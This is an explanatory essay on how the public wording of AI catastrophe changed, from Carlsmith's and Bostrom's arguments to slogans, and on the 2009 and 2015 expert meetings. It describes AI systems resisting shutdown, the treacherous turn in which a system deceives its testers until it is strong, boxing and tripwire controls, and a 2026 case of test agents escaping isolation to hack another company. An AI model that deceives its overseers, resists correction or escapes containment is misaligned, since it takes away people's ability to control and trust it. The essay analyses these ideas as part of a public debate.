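# How the public wording of AI catastrophe has changed, from books to slogans

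## Frames, terms and the length of a message

People have long worried that artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably take control at some stage. For decades the worry was mostly confined to specialists and science fiction. After the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, a much larger public began to argue about whether AI could cause a catastrophe or even human extinction. The wording that public now meets ranges in length from whole books to the single word "doomer", and it appears in book titles, open letters, percentages, insults and the names of government bodies.

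The same worry at three lengths gives a sense of how much can change along the way.

The longest version of the message is a paragraph, condensed here from the six-premise argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Carlsmith (2021) wrote for the grant maker Open Philanthropy. By 2070, engineers will be able to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion, and that plan with a fair understanding of how power works. Companies and states will have strong reasons to build them. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than systems that only look good enough to deploy. Some deployed systems will then seek power and do enormous damage, and their power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its power. That loss will be an existential catastrophe,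 the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put the chance of all this at about 5 percent in 2021 and at more than 10 percent a year later.

The second version, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* from May 2023, is one sentence long. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The third is a six-word slogan, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

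| | Paragraph | Sentence | Slogan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | Six, each open to separate dispute | None | None |
| Conditions | A date, a type of system, and a chain in which each step depends on the earlier ones | None | One: somebody builds "it" |
| Uncertainty | About 5 percent, later above 10 | The word "risk", with no size | None |
| Outcome | Permanent loss of power | Extinction | Everyone dies |
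| Remedy | None | A "global priority", with no measures | Implied: nobody should build it |

As the text gets shorter, it loses its premises first, and most of the uncertainty with them. The remedy also gets clearer. Carlsmith deliberately left aside the question of what to do, while the slogan gives a plain instruction.

The comparison is flawed, though, because Yudkowsky and Soares believe something much stronger than Carlsmith does, so their title is not a shortened version of his argument. It does omit a condition from their own book, where the claim concerns AI built with anything like current techniques. The paragraph and the slogan therefore differ partly because of their length and partly because the writers believe different things.

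When a slogan drops the premises, readers can no longer dispute a single step of the argument and can only accept or reject the slogan as a whole. Carlsmith's overall figure is the probability of the first premise, times the probability of the second if the first holds, and so on through the sixth. Someone who thinks each step is 60 percent likely ends up just under 5 percent. Someone who doubts only the third step can say so and recalculate.

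### What a frame is

The classic definition of framing comes from communication research, in Entman's *Framing* (1993). To frame a situation is to pick out some aspects of it and make them stand out in a text, in a way that promotes a certain view of the problem, its cause, its moral character or its remedy. His example was American foreign news during the Cold War, in which reporters treated a distant civil war as the problem, communist rebels as its source, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

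A frame also depends on what it leaves out. The 2023 sentence contains a problem (extinction) and the beginnings of a remedy (making it a priority), but not who is causing the risk. It describes the risk as coming "from AI", much as a pandemic comes from a virus, and does not mention the companies building AI, although several of their chief executives signed it.

None of this makes the sentence false. Entman's main evidence is an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Given this description, 72 percent chose the certain option. When the experimenters described that option as 400 people dying, only 22 percent chose it, though both descriptions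 were accurate. Calling a warning about AI a "frame" therefore does not settle whether the warning is right or whether it worked. Entman cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not mean it influenced readers.

Sociologists use "frame" more broadly, for the shared schemas by which groups make sense of events, and they study "framing contests" in which groups promote rival schemas. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, applied this to AI, using millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. They found three lasting disputes: how people make AI, what sort of thing it is, and how to use it, above all whether to slow or speed up its development. Their study was exploratory and built a theory without testing one, but people clearly use talk of catastrophe in the third dispute.

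A short framing is a claim about AI catastrophe put in one sentence, phrase, number or label. A channel is the kind of outlet through which a framing reaches people, such as a book, a newspaper, a forum or a company statement.

### Terms that are easy to swap and should not be

An extinction risk is a risk that all humans die. An existential risk is broader, and covers extinction as well as any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm that need not end humanity. If terrorists used AI to design a virus that killed 50 million people, that would be a catastrophe, but the survivors could rebuild. A dictatorship that used AI to rule the whole world permanently would count as an existential catastrophe even if everybody lived.

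Specialists also use these words loosely. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that people on both sides of the debate move between "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" without defining any of them. It proposes using "existential" to mean extinction, since most people in the debate already have that in mind. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), uses a broader definition. It includes near-extinction and a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices, but excludes a world in which AI systems hold political control and leave people largely free in private life. Carlsmith's scenario ends with humanity permanently disempowered, which he treats as an existential catastrophe even if people survive. Two people who give different percentages for "existential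 risk" may therefore disagree about what will happen, or may only be defining the term differently.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Loss of control and extinction can each happen without the other. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could figure in the death of all or almost all humans, first by whether anyone intended the killing. A state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself may intend it. If a genocidal government used an AI weapon that followed its orders exactly, the killing would happen without any loss of human control over the AI.

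It would even count as aligned in one common sense of the word. Alignment in that sense means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, and makers can intend terrible things. Other writers use "alignment" to mean agreement with human values in general, which is much harder to achieve.

Superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) similarly define it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Catastrophe may not require superintelligence. Carlsmith requires only that AI outperform humans at some tasks that bring power, and Cappelen and colleagues describe millions of merely human-level systems in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons. Since September 2026, the Trump administration has also used "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI in general.

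Most slogans evoke a decisive catastrophe, such as an open takeover by an uncontrollable system. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes this from an accumulative catastrophe, in which smaller AI-induced harms gradually wear down economic and political structures until some shock brings an irreversible collapse.

### The argument in outline

The best-known argument for AI catastrophe concerns misaligned systems. In plain steps:

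1. Developers will build AI systems that plan ahead and that surpass people at the tasks that bring power.
2. They will not manage to specify exactly what they want. King Midas got the golden touch he asked for and then could not eat.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, gathers resources and protects its goal from change. A capable planner will therefore tend to do these things whatever its goal is. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.
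4. When people notice that a system has the wrong goal and try to correct it or switch it off, the system will resist, and a sufficiently capable one will win.
5. Humanity then permanently loses its power over its own future, and may die out.

Many versions add a sixth idea, that AI systems will improve their own design so fast that people have little time to react, though Carlsmith puts less weight on this. The number of steps is partly a matter of taste. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) has four, and Cappelen and colleagues use two (AI will become extremely powerful; if it does, it will destroy humanity). Academics also shorten the argument, but they then spend many pages on what could make each premise fail.

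### Why people reject it

Many critics reject the first step of the argument. The computer scientist Newport states his view in the title of *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale, But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, though he still wants outsiders to intervene in how the laboratories behave. A more technical objection is that intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities, so a machine could excel at many of them without being "more intelligent" overall. Others doubt that larger language models will ever learn to plan. These objections are stronger against superintelligence than against the scenario of many human-level systems.

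Another group accepts that AI could become capable enough to be dangerous but doubts that it would have a motive to cause harm. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, says machines will have no drive to preserve themselves unless somebody programs one in. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute doubts that a truly superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. People who believe in instrumental convergence reply that the third step needs no built-in drive, because staying switched on helps with nearly any task.

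Another reply is that people will simply step in. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one." Swoboda and colleagues take this seriously for decisions made before a superintelligence exists, and they point out that campaigners for a pause in AI development want such a decision. They are much more doubtful about plans to shut the system down afterwards, because it could anticipate the attempt. Cappelen and colleagues add that even an early stop would be hard, since each competitor gains by continuing while the others stop.

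The fullest sceptical case is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and expect ordinary engineering to keep it under control through audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and strict limits on what each system can access. To guard against both misuse and misalignment, they would strengthen the possible targets, for example with better cybersecurity, and they call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk". *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by a group of forecasters at the AI Futures Project, argues that control will not be enough without alignment, and that a risk can't be set aside by labelling it speculative. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and OpenAI understood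 what had happened only afterwards. This failure of monitoring complicates the sceptics' position, but the incident was a break-in, a long way from the fifth step, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend better monitoring.

Two objections mostly don't dispute whether the argument is true. The first is that AI becomes dangerous through human carelessness and malice, so spending money on those problems would address the danger without any study of AI takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues reply that nobody has shown why society could not work on both. The second is that talk of extinction is a distraction. In *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie warn that it may keep people from dealing with harms AI already causes or is close to causing, such as bias and fraud. This objection is about framing, and it could be correct even if the argument's five steps were sound.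 Swoboda and colleagues found little support for it, though they concede that some trade-offs exist. One of their examples is California's governor, who signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Their team includes someone on one side of the dispute, since the second author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI development.

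### Nine cases and two questions

- 2014: the philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a book-length version of the argument.
- 2009 to 2026: experts hold meetings and try to agree on a common wording.
- 2023: p(doom), forum shorthand for a person's stated probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe, reaches the general public.
- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety releases its one-sentence statement on extinction.
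- Before and after 2023: newspapers and broadcasters change how they cover the subject.
- Around 2023: "doomer" catches on as an insult for people who expect, or merely fear, that AI will destroy humanity.
- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- September 2026: after years of warnings from AI companies, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigns with a post that goes viral.
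- 2025 and 2026: governments rename their AI bodies and then, in Washington, the subject itself.

The list is not enough to show that public wording became shorter. Short versions existed by 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", so long as it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Long versions also persist, since the slogan of 2025 appears on the cover of a book. To find a trend, one would have to compare what the public read and heard in each period, rather than one famous book with one famous post.

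Judging whether shorter wording made the debate worse would require a measure of a good debate and a way to separate the effect of brevity from everything else that changed after 2022, including the size of the audience, the money at stake and the AI systems themselves. The Center for AI Safety expected brevity to help, and introduced its one-sentence statement as a way to "open up discussion".

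## Bostrom's Superintelligence and what the public kept of it

People who quote I. J. Good's 1965 line about the last invention tend to leave out its proviso that the machine be docile. James Barrat noticed that they usually skip the opening of the paper too, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his 2013 book *Our Final Invention*. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, one of the founding texts on AI catastrophe, begins with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine.

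Good called a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good had described the idea as early as 1959, according to Muehlhauser's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). In 1998, aged 82, he wrote a biographical note for an award ceremony, though Barrat reports that nobody read it aloud. In the note, Good said he now suspected that the word "survival" in his earlier writing should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

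Those few lines don't address what goals the machines would have. In the early 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the term "Friendly AI" for an AI whose goals are good for people. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, borrowed the term and wrote that a superintelligence's top goal should be friendliness. He thought such a system would keep its goal, much as a true friend does not want to become somebody who would hurt you. Specialists now mostly say "aligned" instead of "friendly".

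The third ingredient was the category of existential risk, which Bostrom set out in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. An existential risk is both global and terminal, and threatens "Earth-originating intelligent life" or its potential. He divided such disasters into bangs (sudden extinction), crunches (humanity survives but never develops further), shrieks (it develops into something narrow and undesirable) and whimpers (what we value slowly disappears). In a tentative ranking by probability, "badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth among the bangs, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that gets shut down.

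*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that the definition is needlessly strict, so that events causing suffering across the whole planet fall into a lesser class. Bostrom had written that calling a disaster endurable does not make it acceptable. That answers the charge of callousness, but his scheme still directs attention to the disasters in its top category.

### What the book argues

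*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* came out in Britain in July 2014, when Bostrom was running the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He describes several routes to an intellect far beyond ours. Engineers might program or evolve an AI, or scan a human brain in fine detail and run the copy on a computer. Genetic selection could make people cleverer, implants could connect brains to machines, and better networks could make organisations smarter. He thinks machines are likely to get there first, and hardly anybody who repeats his argument mentions the other routes.

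Next comes speed, which he puts as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. If the system mostly improves itself, that effort grows in proportion to its intelligence. Its intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, but only steadily if recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence. So Good's intelligence explosion needs an extra assumption about how hard improvement becomes, and nobody knows how to measure that difficulty. Bostrom argues that a fast takeoff is likely enough to plan for, and that it could give the first project a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world.

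Bostrom's account of what the leading system would do with that advantage rests on two theses he had already set out in a journal article, *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that "more or less any level of intelligence" can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is less than wisdom. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, and does not imply that engineers could easily give a machine whatever goal they liked. Bostrom left open whether there are objective moral truths, since the thesis could hold even if there are, because a brilliant planner might lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them.

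The second thesis is instrumental convergence, and Bostrom allowed exceptions here as well. For instance, an agent would normally protect its goal from change, but it might rewrite the goal to make its promises credible. The researcher Stephen Omohundro had written of basic "AI drives", a term Bostrom granted was short and evocative. But he objected that "drive" suggests an urge, and that nobody would say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, even though doing so is useful.

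Bostrom combines these theses in a chapter titled "Is the default outcome doom?" He argues that the first superintelligence may be able to shape the future, could easily have goals unlike ours, and would probably have reasons to gather resources without limit. Those resources could include the atoms in our bodies and many others that we depend on. The machine could therefore have both the power and a reason to do things that kill everybody.

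In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the book, Bostrom argues that testing an AI before release may not show whether it is safe. In his scenario, driverless vehicles and military robots make fewer mistakes as they improve, and the public concludes that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then test a much more general system in a closed environment, where it behaves well, and they release it. But a system with the wrong goal has good reason to behave well while it is weak, and Bostrom calls its later change in behavior the treacherous turn. This turn need not involve a long-planned deception. An AI told to make its sponsor happy might be pleasant company for years, until it becomes intelligent enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

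If we should expect good behaviour from safe and dangerous systems alike, then no record of good behaviour, however long, can show that a system is safe. Taken strictly, this means a machine already in use could be dangerous and behaving well only until it has a chance to do harm. Bostrom does not think this makes the problem hopeless, and the rest of the book is largely about what he calls the control problem. Some methods limit what the system can do, for example by isolating it or by adding tripwires that shut it down. He expects these to work only temporarily, at best. Others shape the system's goals, either by specifying a goal directly or, more promisingly in his view, by having the system work out what people would want if they had thought longer and knew more.

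### How the book hedges

Bostrom writes in the preface that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong", the first line that the blog post *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* (2016) copies out. He apologises for the "possibly", "might" and "could well" throughout the text, but insists that he placed each one deliberately. He adds that even these are not enough and that he may have missed something that overturns his conclusions. He still published because he thought the usual alternative, ignoring the subject for now, was worse.

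Some of Bostrom's claims are strong even with their qualifiers. He wrote that whoever built an AI with an adult's grasp of language would "in all likelihood" be at most a very short step from building one that could do everything else. A blogger's *Book review* (2026) calls this mistaken, because computers now handle language but, in the reviewer's view, have not reached general intelligence. That verdict depends on what counts as understanding, as the reviewer partly admits, and on how long a very short step may take.

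Bostrom did not expect many readers. In *Book review*, Chace quotes him saying he wrote for an earlier version of himself, which "could prove a narrow demographic", and complains about unexplained words such as "irenic". The book still reached number 17 on the *New York Times* list of science bestsellers for August 2014.

Bostrom's own writing also contributed to the loss of caution, because some of his sentences are very quotable. The story of the treacherous turn ends with "And so we boldly go toward our doom." Near the end of the book he compares humanity to small children playing with a bomb, which *The Observer* made a headline in 2016. The owl on the cover comes from his fable about sparrows who want to raise an owl as a servant and put off the question of how to tame it. The fable is much easier to retell than the book's many hedges, such as "probably".

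### The paperclips

Bostrom's first example of a bad goal, in 2002, was solving a mathematical problem. He imagined people giving this task to a superintelligence, which turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculator and kills the person who asked. Ten years later he suggested counting the grains of sand on Boracay, a Philippine island, then calculating the decimals of pi, and third, making paperclips, which was the only one of these examples that caught on.

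Paperclips appear twice in Bostrom's 2003 paper. He first uses them to illustrate that an artificial mind need not share human motives, since its sole goal could be something completely arbitrary. He returns to them after arguing that the first superintelligence might well be unrivalled and able to thwart any interference, when he lists ways of failing to give it good goals. Its creators might have it serve only themselves. Well-meaning programmers might make a big mistake in designing its goals. That could produce a machine that turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories, or one that builds a false utopia that has lost something essential to human life.

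Innovation Toronto's *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control*, a popular retelling, opens with the same thought experiment and quotes the line about the factories, but its summary differs from the original in three places.

| | The 2003 paper | The retelling's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the goal | A design mistake by well-meaning programmers | The AI "decides" to amass paperclips |
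| Why nobody stops it | The first superintelligence may have no rival | It improves itself and resists interference |
| Certainty | This "could" result from a mistake | It "eventually" happens, in a scenario we are to imagine |

The worst of these changes is the word "decides". Anyone who hears this version will wonder why something so clever would choose something so stupid, which is a fair objection to the retelling. In the original, people give the machine the paperclip goal by accident, and it uses its intelligence to pursue that goal. Without the programmers, the story is about a mad machine and no longer points to anything an engineer could do about the problem.

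Longer retellings do better. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on the forum where much of this debate took place, uses the scenario to illustrate the orthogonality thesis. In it, people die as a side effect of the machine's acquisition of resources. The entry also explains that the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximiser and paperclips carry no emotional charge, whereas a machine designed to cure cancer would set readers arguing about cancer.

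In the book, Bostrom also answers the most common objection, which is that we could ask for fewer paperclips. Few people who joke about paperclips seem to know his answer. Hogarth, an investor who later chaired the British government's AI safety body, retells it in *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom* with a target of 1,000. The machine makes 1,000 paperclips but can never completely rule out that it made only 999, so it commandeers the resources of the universe to keep checking.

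The 2003 paper also concluded that the safest course was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", advice that sounds odd today. Bostrom reasoned that superintelligence could protect humanity from other dangers, above all nanotechnology. As with Good, people later remembered the warning but forgot the recommendation.

### Musk and Hawking in 2014

*Superintelligence* is full of qualifiers. At the beginning of August 2014 Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter, adding that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Within days his tweet had led to a headline in *The Times* of London: "Artificial intelligence 'may wipe out the human race'".

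Musk made his more famous remark on 24 October, at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and TechCrunch was among the outlets that spread it. "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon," he said. He went on to describe the man in such stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon, but fails. That man is a decent short illustration of Bostrom's control problem, but the demon is misleading because demons are malicious, and Bostrom had explained at length that a dangerous AI needs no malice. Musk also said that he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight.

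Stephen Hawking's warning is often put beside Musk's, but it owed less to Bostrom's book. On 2 December 2014, Hawking told the BBC that "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". He had been asked about the new software that helped him to speak, and he said that the primitive AI of the day had proved very useful. He worried that a full AI would redesign itself ever faster, while slow biological evolution would leave humans unable to compete. This is Good's intelligence explosion, but Hawking left out the orthogonality thesis, which is needed to explain why being outclassed should be fatal.

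Hawking had also spoken up before the book was published. On 1 May 2014 *The Independent* carried an article he wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that success in creating AI could be the biggest event in human history, and might be the last "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". They named Bostrom's institute among the few places studying the risks, so he and Hawking drew on the same circle, but the dates rule out *Superintelligence* as the source of Hawking's idea.

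Bill Gates also recommended the book in March 2015, and Sam Altman wrote that year that it was the best thing he had read on the subject. In December, Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI to build advanced AI safely. This was close to the advice in the 2003 paper, which they may or may not have read.

By then the press had its own vocabulary. *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian's (2015) profile of Bostrom for *The New Yorker*, had a subtitle about whether AI would bring "utopia or destruction". Bostrom had earlier described outcomes between those two, which he called crunches, shrieks and whimpers. Public discussion has almost entirely ignored them, along with the false utopia of 2003, perhaps because a disappointing future is less newsworthy.

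### Russell and Ord choose other words

Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, left both "superintelligence" and "existential" out of the title of his own book, *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019). He also gave the source of the danger a new name, the "standard model", by which he means the ordinary practice of giving a machine a fixed objective and judging it by how well it achieves that objective. The practice is harmless while machines are weak but becomes dangerous when they are powerful, because people can't write down everything they care about. By using this name, Russell presents the problem as part of his colleagues' daily work rather than as philosophy. He can also treat systems already in use, such as social media algorithms that learn to maximise clicks, as small examples of the same mistake.

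He uses "beneficial" instead of "friendly", and defines a beneficial machine as one whose actions we can expect to achieve our objectives rather than its own. It should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those are, and learn about them from what people do. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, since their reaching for the switch is evidence that it has misunderstood what they want.

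Brevity alone doesn't explain what the paperclip story lost in retelling. Russell illustrates instrumental convergence with a robot whose only task is to fetch the coffee: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." That sentence is shorter than almost any version of the paperclip story, yet it explains why a machine might resist being switched off without invoking a drive, a demon or hatred.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, made different changes in *The Precipice* (2020). He defined existential risk in terms of "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", rather than Bostrom's Earth-originating intelligent life, and explained that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. The plainer word suits a book that appeals to what people owe their ancestors and descendants. Ord also wrote of "unaligned artificial intelligence" where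 Bostrom in 2002 had written of badly programmed superintelligence. Researchers themselves used "unaligned" by 2020, and it fits systems that learn from data better than "programmed" does.

The precipice of Ord's title is the time since the first atomic test in 1945, in which humanity has had the power to destroy itself without the wisdom to be sure of avoiding it. AI is one danger on a list, as it was in 2002, but it is now at the top. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within the next hundred years at 1 in 10, against 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. He warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means anything from about 3 to 30 percent. The estimate sounds more certain when people quote "one in ten" without that range.

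Both writers found calmer words than "doom", but neither's wording became standard. Yudkowsky and Soares were blunter in 2025, stating their conclusion in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Meanwhile, "superintelligence" came into official use in Washington.

### A story that is easy to tell

Some scholars think the stories themselves are the problem, however carefully an author tells them. In the summer of 2020, Chubb, Reed and Cowling held online interviews with 25 academics from fields including computing, literature, education and AI ethics for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022). They asked which stories about AI dominate, who tells them and which are missing. One interviewee, from the arts and humanities, said the "wonderful stories" in the books by Bostrom and Tegmark make the emergence of a dangerous AI very easy to talk about, but that this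 doesn't necessarily make it the greatest risk.

That was one person's remark, and it did not concern Russell or Ord, but the wider group was sympathetic to it. Nearly all said that superintelligence was more fiction than reality, often mentioning *The Terminator*. Chubb and colleagues report that the interviewees disagreed about how likely superintelligence was but agreed that the topic distracted from other things, including critical and diverse voices. They wanted more stories about ordinary uses of AI and what people hope to get from it.

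This evidence is thin. Chubb and colleagues say openly that they studied what researchers believe about public stories and did not examine the stories or the public. They also assumed in their interview questions that some narratives dominate. The date matters too, because one scientist dismissed the threat by arguing that no system could do anything like what most humans can do, which was much easier to say in 2020 than it is now.

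Defenders of the books reply that the stories were never forecasts. Philosophers use artificial cases to isolate a single point, and the LessWrong entry makes clear that paperclips were a deliberately dull choice. Defenders also argue that how easily a danger can be made into a story doesn't show how serious it is. Plane crashes make better stories than heart disease and kill far fewer people, but nuclear war also makes a good story, and nobody worries less about it for that reason.

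Russell answered the complaint about distraction by revising a comparison made by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had likened worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there. Companies were spending heavily to build general AI, so he thought it reasonable to ask what would happen if they succeeded.

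The interviews give the defenders some support. When the academics described the dominant stories, the first theme to emerge was surveillance and the loss of privacy, and several cited films about Facebook and Cambridge Analytica, the firm that harvested Facebook users' data. Evidently, people were telling stories about immediate harms too. The interviewees may still be right that Bostrom's scenarios get more attention than they deserve, but finding out would require measuring that attention.

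## Expert meetings and the wording they agreed on, 2009 to 2026

Bostrom could decide for himself how much to hedge each claim in his book, but a group that publishes a text together has to find wording that all its members will sign, including those who disagree with each other. Readers therefore learn what every member would accept, which may be much less than what most of them believe.

### Asilomar, 2009

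In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term effects of AI. It met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants. They were established researchers, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, and none came from Bostrom's institute or Yudkowsky's.

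In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". They treated loss of control as a fear that lay people had picked up from novels and films. Their own phrase for what might go wrong was "rough edges", which covered problems such as privacy, clever malware and legal liability. Some panelists wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better. One subgroup suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. "Overall" implies that not everybody was sceptical, but the chairs did not report how many dissented or how strongly.

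*The New York Times* covered the meeting in July under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". A month later, the chairs published nearly the opposite view in their report. Selman recalled in later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside the field "too alarmist". He added that five years on, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had started to work.

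Horvitz later set up a hundred-year programme of AI studies at Stanford. Its founding memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), gave "Loss of control of AI systems" its own heading, next to privacy, law and warfare. Horvitz now thought the subject deserved study, but he had not become an alarmist. He wrote that people's anxieties needed an answer "even if they are unwarranted" and worried that such fears might hold up valuable research.

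### Puerto Rico and the letter of 2015

From 2 to 5 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation led by the physicist Max Tegmark, brought about 70 people to a hotel in San Juan. They included AI builders from universities and companies as well as economists, lawyers and ethicists. The organisers kept the media out and promised not to share anybody's remarks without permission, according to their page *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). Elon Musk discussed an intelligence explosion on stage, McMillan reported in *Wired* (*AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds*, 2015).

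The open letter that followed on 11 January, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is much calmer. The signatories recommend more research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and write that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The most negative word in the letter is "pitfalls". It does not contain "extinction", "superintelligence", "danger" or even "risk", and "control" appears only in "control theory", a branch of engineering.

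A research paper that accompanied the letter under the same title contains the stronger material. In it, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) set out the argument from instrumental convergence, citing Bostrom, and discussed the intelligence explosion, quoting the 2009 panel's scepticism about it. They justified the research with a claim a sceptic could accept, that the chance of building systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks was only "non-negligible", and compared the research to insuring a home without expecting a fire.

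Many did sign, including Yann LeCun, Etzioni and Blaise Agüera y Arcas. Agüera y Arcas later co-wrote an essay warning that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares also signed.

The headlines were less restrained. BBC News' *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* contradicted the letter, whose signatories had asked for "expanded research". At CNET, Statt (2015) opened *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", though he placed it decades away. Live Science ran *Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over, Top Scientists Warn*, and Gizmodo ran *How AI Could Ruin Humanity, According to Smart Humans*. In *The Independent*, Griffin (2015) had a fair headline about a call for research to avoid dangers, above a picture of out-of-control computers from the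 film *I, Robot*.

Some outlets reported the letter more accurately. The news agency AFP called its story *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), and The Register (2015) remarked that the letter was much more upbeat than Hawking's and Musk's own warnings. The Register still quoted those warnings, as did Live Science, and the BBC quoted Hawking's. The organisers had agreed on mild wording that gave reporters no memorable sentence about danger, but Hawking and Musk, two of the most famous people who then signed the letter, had supplied several in the previous three months.

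The organisers complained about the media coverage. Tegmark (2015), in *Let's Get Prepared!*, invited people to read the letter and wonder how the media could call it "apocalyptic" within a day. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, told a *Popular Science* reporter that the focus on superintelligence alarmed her. The institute still seemed to welcome the attention, since its announcement, Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015), lists the BBC, CNET and Live Science among its sample coverage.

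Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) angrily defended the letter and accused journalists of lying to their readers. The reporter soon had to update the article, because Musk had announced $10 million for research, which the institute would distribute as grants, and had spoken of scenarios in which "recovery of human civilization does not occur". The reporter conceded that he had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. Headline writers had misreported the letter, but some of the people behind it were as worried as the headlines suggested.

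### What the mild wording hid

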